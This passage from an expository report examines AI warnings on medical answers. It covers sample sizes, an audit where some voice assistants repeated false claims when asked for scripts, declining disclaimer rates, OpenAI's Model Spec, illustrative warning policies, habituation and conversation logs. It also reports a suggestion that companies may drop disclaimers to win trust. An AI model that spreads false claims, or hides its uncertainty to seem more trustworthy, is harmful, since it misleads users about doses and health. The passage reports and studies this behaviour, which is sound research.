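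| Zhou, Tu and colleagues | Comfort with AI, measured beforehand | Risk cards or usual notice | Text only |
| Lussier-Daigneault | Not varied | Present or absent, always written | Text, audio or video content |

Researchers have combined each pair of factors in some form, but no study quite matches the dose case. Gaiser and Utz combined modality with the credibility of a website that the assistant cited, not the credibility of the assistant itself. Lussier-Daigneault combined modality with a warning, but varied only the modality of the content, and the warning came from someone other than the content's author. Zhou, Tu and colleagues looked at whether people's prior comfort with AI changed the effect of a warning, but they could not assign that comfort at random.

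Sample size may be one reason nobody has combined speech, warnings and trust in one experiment. An experiment needs about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between speech and text, which is roughly the effect Gaiser and Utz found. Testing whether a warning's effect differs by that much between speech and text requires about 2,000 people. Testing whether that difference depends on trust, again by a quarter of a standard deviation, requires about 8,000. These figures assume equal groups and one measurement per person. Researchers could use far fewer people by giving each person many questions and recording their confidence before and after each warning.

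## Warnings in the AI products people use

AI companies already choose which warnings their users see and hear, though no experiment has yet tested trust, warnings and speech together. The most familiar is a generic notice, such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of ChatGPT's window.

A notice that appears with every answer gives a regular user no information about any particular answer. In voice mode, she may miss it entirely unless the assistant reads it aloud or she looks at a screen. Missing it matters little to a daily user, who has already learned from it that the assistant makes mistakes, but it could matter more to someone who talks to a relative's smart speaker, since she may never have seen it.

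Voice assistants sometimes give false answers. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims, five of them about health. For each claim, it asked each assistant whether the claim was true, asked a question that assumed it was true, and asked for a script that presented it as true. Gemini Live repeated the false claim in 14 of 60 tests, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Alexa+ in none.

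Most of these failures came from the requests for scripts, where ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live each failed about half the time. In the 40 tests that resembled ordinary questions, each assistant failed only three to five times. On health claims, Gemini Live failed once in 15 tests and ChatGPT Voice never did. But the claims were falsehoods already spreading online, and an assistant may well reject a known hoax more reliably than it avoids a dosing error.

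In the audit, Blachez and colleagues scored each of the assistants' replies as refuting the false claim, avoiding the question or giving false information. They had no separate score for a false answer that carried a warning. They tested no listeners, so the results don't measure whether anyone believed the false answers.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

A voice assistant will speak a warning if it is part of the answer itself. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often answers contain one type of warning. They asked 17 language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek 500 medical questions drawn from common internet searches, three times each.

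An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated the model's limits, for example "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The researchers searched for such phrases by computer and also reviewed answers by hand. Advice to consult a doctor did not count, so an answer that ended with "check with a pharmacist" would have been recorded as having no disclaimer.

| Models from | Average share with a disclaimer | Individual models |
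|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | From 6% (Grok Beta) to 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 7.5% | 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2025 | 0.97% | From 0% (GPT-4.5 and Grok 3) to 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The years in the table refer to the models. Sharma and colleagues ran every test between February and April 2025, so the table compares generations of models and does not show what users saw each year. The 2022 figure comes from a single model. The 2024 average depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash; the other eight models from that year average between 1% and 2%. The researchers used the models through the interfaces meant for software developers, so their count leaves out any notice in a company's own app.

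Disclaimers hardly declined for medication questions, such as one about a painkiller, because they were rare from the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety. None of the 2023 or 2025 models included any in answers to medication questions.

The researchers also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images. They report that the average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models, but the 1.05% figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, and the average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. The rate therefore probably fell by about half.

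Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues see this as a safety concern, since even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor, but a more accurate model also makes fewer errors that need a warning. The researchers did not report whether disclaimers had appeared more often with wrong answers, which we would need to know to judge whether the lost ones were useful. They did find more disclaimers on high-risk images. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added one to 52% of the mammograms that looked most like cancer, compared with 34% of all mammograms. A patient could learn from such a disclaimer that the stakes are high, but not whether the answer is doubtful.

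The 2026 *Curbside Chatbots* audit found such a disclaimer in 11% of answers, well above Sharma's figure for 2025. But the audit used different questions and models that varied widely, so the higher figure doesn't show that disclaimers have returned. Far more of the audit's answers recommended a professional, so an answer without a disclaimer can still direct the user to someone qualified.

It is unclear why the companies' models dropped disclaimers, because the companies do not publish the relevant details of their training. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that removing disclaimers may be a way to win trust and increase use. That would make sense if disclaimers lower people's opinion of an assistant, as they seemed to in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but less so if users generally took them as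 a sign of honesty.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An update in August had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

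Being truthful about uncertainty favours answer-specific warnings over a standard caveat on every medical answer.

In an older version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) used incorrect medication doses as an example of a mistake a model might make while trying to help. It listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of such mistakes, along with avoiding them and giving users the information to decide for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the current version replaces the categories for execution errors and misaligned goals with a broader one, failures that originate with the model.

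The current Spec also covers warnings about the user's own plans. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences" and to raise them when appropriate, but to leave the decision to the user. So if the woman with the painkiller mentions that she has been drinking, the assistant could warn her about the alcohol even if it is certain of the normal dose. A user who hears both kinds of warning in the same tone may not realise that only one of them casts doubt on the answer.

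Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. An approach based on character presumably leaves the model more room to judge whether a caveat is worth adding. But the OpenAI guidance also leaves a good deal to judgement, since "when appropriate" sets no rate of warnings and the October update dropped most of the rules on style.

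Written guidance is also a poor record of what users get. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). To find out whether a model warns at the right moments, researchers would need a count like Sharma's, with each answer also marked right or wrong.

### How often an assistant should warn

A developer who makes warnings rarer can make each one more informative, but more errors will have no warning. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers about doses, 100 of them wrong, and the user acts on any answer she is more than 80% sure of. The table compares three illustrative policies, assuming that she notices every warning and knows how often each policy gives one.

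| Policy | Warnings | Confidence after a warning | Wrong answers without a warning | Wrong answers she follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 90% of wrong answers, 60% of correct ones | 630 | 86% | 10 | 100 |
| Moderate: 60% of wrong answers, 10% of correct ones | 150 | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| Sparing: 30% of wrong answers, 1% of correct ones | 39 | 23% | 70 | 70 |

The frequent policy flags nearly every wrong answer, but she follows them anyway because she is still 86% sure after a warning. The moderate policy stops her from following 60 wrong answers but leads to 90 unnecessary calls to the pharmacist. The sparing policy stops only 30 but leads to just nine unnecessary calls. The moderate policy's extra calls are probably worth it for a drug where a small overdose is dangerous, but they may not be for a question about vitamin C.

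Leaving out a warning also does harm, which grows with her trust in the warnings. If she has learned that the assistant warns her when it is unsure, she will take its silence as reassurance, including on the 70 wrong answers that get no warning under the sparing policy.

A model that was better at recognising its own errors could flag more of them without adding false alarms. Until developers have one, they have to choose between missing more errors and raising more false alarms.

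### Habituation and false alarms

Habituation is a decline in people's response to something they encounter repeatedly. It can happen even if every warning is correct, and it mainly affects whether people notice the warning. False alarms instead give people a reason to believe the next warning less. Changing a warning's appearance might win back attention, but it would not restore trust lost to false alarms.

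Habituation could reverse the ranking of the policies in the table. If the user comes to notice only half of the moderate policy's 150 warnings, she follows 70 wrong answers instead of 40. The sparing policy does at least as well if she still notices all 39 of its warnings, and it leads to nine unnecessary calls rather than about 45. An experiment with attentive new users would not show this effect, so the moderate policy would look clearly safer.

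False alarms are common even when a warning is quite informative. Under the moderate policy, 90 of the 150 warnings (60%) accompany correct answers. If the assistant improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, but still warns at the same rates for correct and wrong answers, it gives 105 warnings per 1,000 answers, and 99 of them (94%) are false alarms. The share of false alarms rises because fewer answers are wrong, although the likelihood ratio is still 6.

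Of the answers that carry a warning, 6% are wrong, compared with only about 0.4% of those without one. A user who remembers only how her warned answers turned out would miss this difference and conclude that the warnings are nearly worthless. Few people could work out the difference from experience, particularly since they rarely learn the truth about answers they didn't check. A user who ignores a warning and comes to no harm may also count it as a false alarm even though the dose was wrong.

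There is little measured evidence on AI warnings. In the closest result, Srinivasan and Thomason found that reasons for doubt helped trusting users less when the AI gave them on every problem. Habituation and false alarms could each explain this, but the constant warnings were also less well targeted, which alone could explain the result. The research on product familiarity that Wogalter and colleagues describe and Cranor's point about false alarms, both mentioned earlier, are also consistent with the finding.

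Most experiments on AI warnings are too short to detect these effects. Bo and colleagues' experiment took about ten minutes, while someone who asks an assistant one medical question a day could see hundreds of caveats in a year. Participants also can't recognise false alarms if they never learn the correct answers. A better experiment would run for weeks and let people find out which warnings were justified.

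### What recorded conversations show

In November 2026, Biswas and Lin published an analysis of real-world conversation logs from April 2023 to October 2025. They studied 368,644 user replies to claims or recommendations that could be checked. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

This scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned the answer at least 70% of the time. Requests for technical help were over-represented in that group and writing tasks were under-represented, perhaps because people can tell an answer was wrong when their code still doesn't run.

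When an answer had a disclaimer, users were 47% more likely to check it and 67% more likely to dispute it, relative to carrying on, after adjusting for topic, length and model. When the assistant suggested verifying the information, which is closest to the pharmacist line, the increases were 23% and 24%.

These results don't establish that warnings work, because assistants may add disclaimers mostly to difficult or sensitive questions, which users would have queried anyway. An annoying disclaimer could also provoke an argument without making anyone more careful about the facts. The sample is also limited to people who shared a conversation publicly or agreed to have it recorded. An AI model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases it missed.

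The other 71.3% of replies count as accepting the answer, meaning only that the user carried on without visibly questioning it. The user may have believed the answer, missed the warning, or doubted the answer but not cared enough to ask. If a disclaimer led ten more users in every hundred to consult a pharmacist, and all ten then came back with their next question, the acceptance rate would not change. The rate also excludes users who never replied.

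Even visible checking is a doubtful sign of distrust, because the user is asking the same assistant that gave the answer. A trusting user who asks "Are you sure?", hears "yes" and takes the dose still counts as having checked the answer.
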